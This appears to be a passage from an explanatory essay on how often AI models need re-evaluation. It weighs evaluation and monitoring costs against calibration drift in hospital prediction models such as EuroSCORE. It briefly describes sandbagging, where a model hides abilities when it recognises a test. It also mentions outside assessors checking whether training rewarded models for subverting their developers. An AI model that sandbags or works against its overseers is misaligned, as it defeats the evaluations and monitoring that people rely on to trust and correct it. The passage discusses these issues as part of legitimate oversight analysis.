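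Re-evaluating a model more often doesn't help if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI lists *sandbagging*, in which a model performs worse on an evaluation than it would in real use, as a subject for further research. A model that hides an ability in one evaluation can hide it in the next, so a shorter interval would only add more misleading results.

### What evaluations cost in practice

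Companies seldom publish what an evaluation costs, but they have disclosed some of the time and computing power involved. According to the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, and one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. At an assumed $20,000 per person-month, those 24 person-months would cost $480,000. With L at $1,000, the best interval between assessments would be 31 days, about a quarter of the time this one takes.

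Apollo will examine four claims, including whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that another assessor, METR, will look at OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The assessors have four months, so they can follow up leads that they would not pursue in a pre-release test, but horizons could also double in that time. Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

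The cost of continuous monitoring grows with use, not with the number of evaluations. OpenAI runs detectors on each piece of text that certain models produce and passes suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern, and estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. A company that spent $250,000 a day on computing for monitored work would spend about $50,000 more a day on monitoring, enough to pay for one of the evaluations in the example.

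No schedule of evaluations would be fast enough for an agent that could break into another company's computers within hours, so monitoring it may be well worth the 20%. But the same monitoring would be a poor way to find out whether users still like long answers.

Testing can also delay a product's release. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow the release of models, and that securing its research systems brought "great cost and delays". The cost of such delays belongs in c, along with salaries and computing. If a round of testing delays a release by five days, and each day is worth $100,000, it adds $500,000 to the $50,000 evaluation, and the best interval rises from 10 days to 33. Testing a copy of the model while the release goes ahead avoids this cost but gives up the chance to stop a dangerous release.

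### How hospitals keep prediction models current

Medicine has dealt with ageing models for longer. Doctors use clinical prediction models to estimate risks such as a patient's chance of dying after surgery. Such a model is *calibrated* if about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk of dying do die. As treatment improves and the patient population changes, predicted and actual risks diverge, which researchers call *calibration drift*.

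EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of death from heart surgery, used data from patients operated on in 1995. *EuroSCORE II* (2012) describes its successor, which Nashef and colleagues built using data on patients from 2010. About 3.9% of these patients died, but the logistic version of the older model predicted 7.6%. A surgeon who relied on the older model would have told patients that their operations were nearly twice as dangerous as they were, and a hospital with an average death rate would have seemed excellent.

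Ranking accuracy, a common measure of model quality, can miss this kind of drift. Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, trained models on admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and followed their performance for nine years. The models kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before, but increasingly overestimated the risks. Similarly, a reward model could still pick the better of two answers while overestimating how much people now prefer it.

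If the model still ranks patients well, a hospital can correct it by adding one constant to the logarithm of the predicted odds. To bring an average risk of 7.6% down to 3.9%, the constant is about −0.71, which roughly halves every patient's predicted odds of dying. A predicted risk of 20% becomes 11%. If the model no longer ranks patients well, the hospital needs to re-estimate the effect of each risk factor or build a new model, which takes more data.

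The number of patients limits how soon a hospital can detect the drift. Suppose the old model predicts a death rate of 7.6% and the true rate is 3.9%. Among 100 patients, the hospital would expect 7.6 deaths and see about four, a difference of 1.4 standard deviations. Among 1,000, it would expect 76 and see 39, a difference of 4.4 standard deviations. A hospital with 100 operations a month would therefore learn little from a monthly check, and could sensibly review the model after every few hundred patients rather than on fixed dates.

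Hospitals soon learn whether a patient survived, but AI developers have no such record for much of the advice their assistants give, or for catastrophes that have never happened. They have to rely on indirect tests for these, and frequent testing can't make up for not knowing the outcome.
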